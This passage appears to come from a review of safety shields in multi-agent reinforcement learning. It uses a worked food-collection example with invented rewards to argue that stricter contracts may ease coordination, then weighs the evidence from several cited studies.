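### Learning to coordinate

None of the five studies compares a compositional shield with a monolithic one, and all of them train a single agent. With several agents, blocking safe joint actions can have an additional benefit. Because the agents learn at the same time, the same action may bring a high reward at one point in training and a low reward later. If a mask leaves a teammate only one action, that teammate becomes predictable, and the others learn in a stable environment.

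A food-collection task in which two agents must load each item together shows how large the effect could be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each agent has five actions, loading together earns 10, and a monolithic shield blocks an agent from loading alone, with a penalty of −5 for proposing it. The shield allows 17 of the 25 joint actions: the one in which both agents load and the 16 in which neither does.

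If the teammate still chooses at random, it loads one time in five. Proposing to load then earns

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2

on average, while doing anything else earns 0. Each agent learns not to load, which makes loading even less rewarding for the other. Loading pays on average only if the teammate does it more than a third of the time. A contract that leaves both agents just the load action at that moment permits one joint action instead of 17, and the agents collect the food on the first attempt.

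Adalat and colleagues argue that a stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn. Their experiments fit this argument but do not test it, because none of them compares two contracts that both permit the best joint behaviour and differ only in how much else they allow.

The most direct support comes from Melcer and colleagues' momentum task, where agents that saw only positions earned about ten points more under the stricter, decentralised shield. Easier coordination could explain this, but so could differences in how the two shields replace actions.

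Other results suggest no effect or a harmful one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues report learning curves that look similar under the state-factored and monolithic shields. Xiao and colleagues attribute extra steps and worse policies to waiting at the borders between components.
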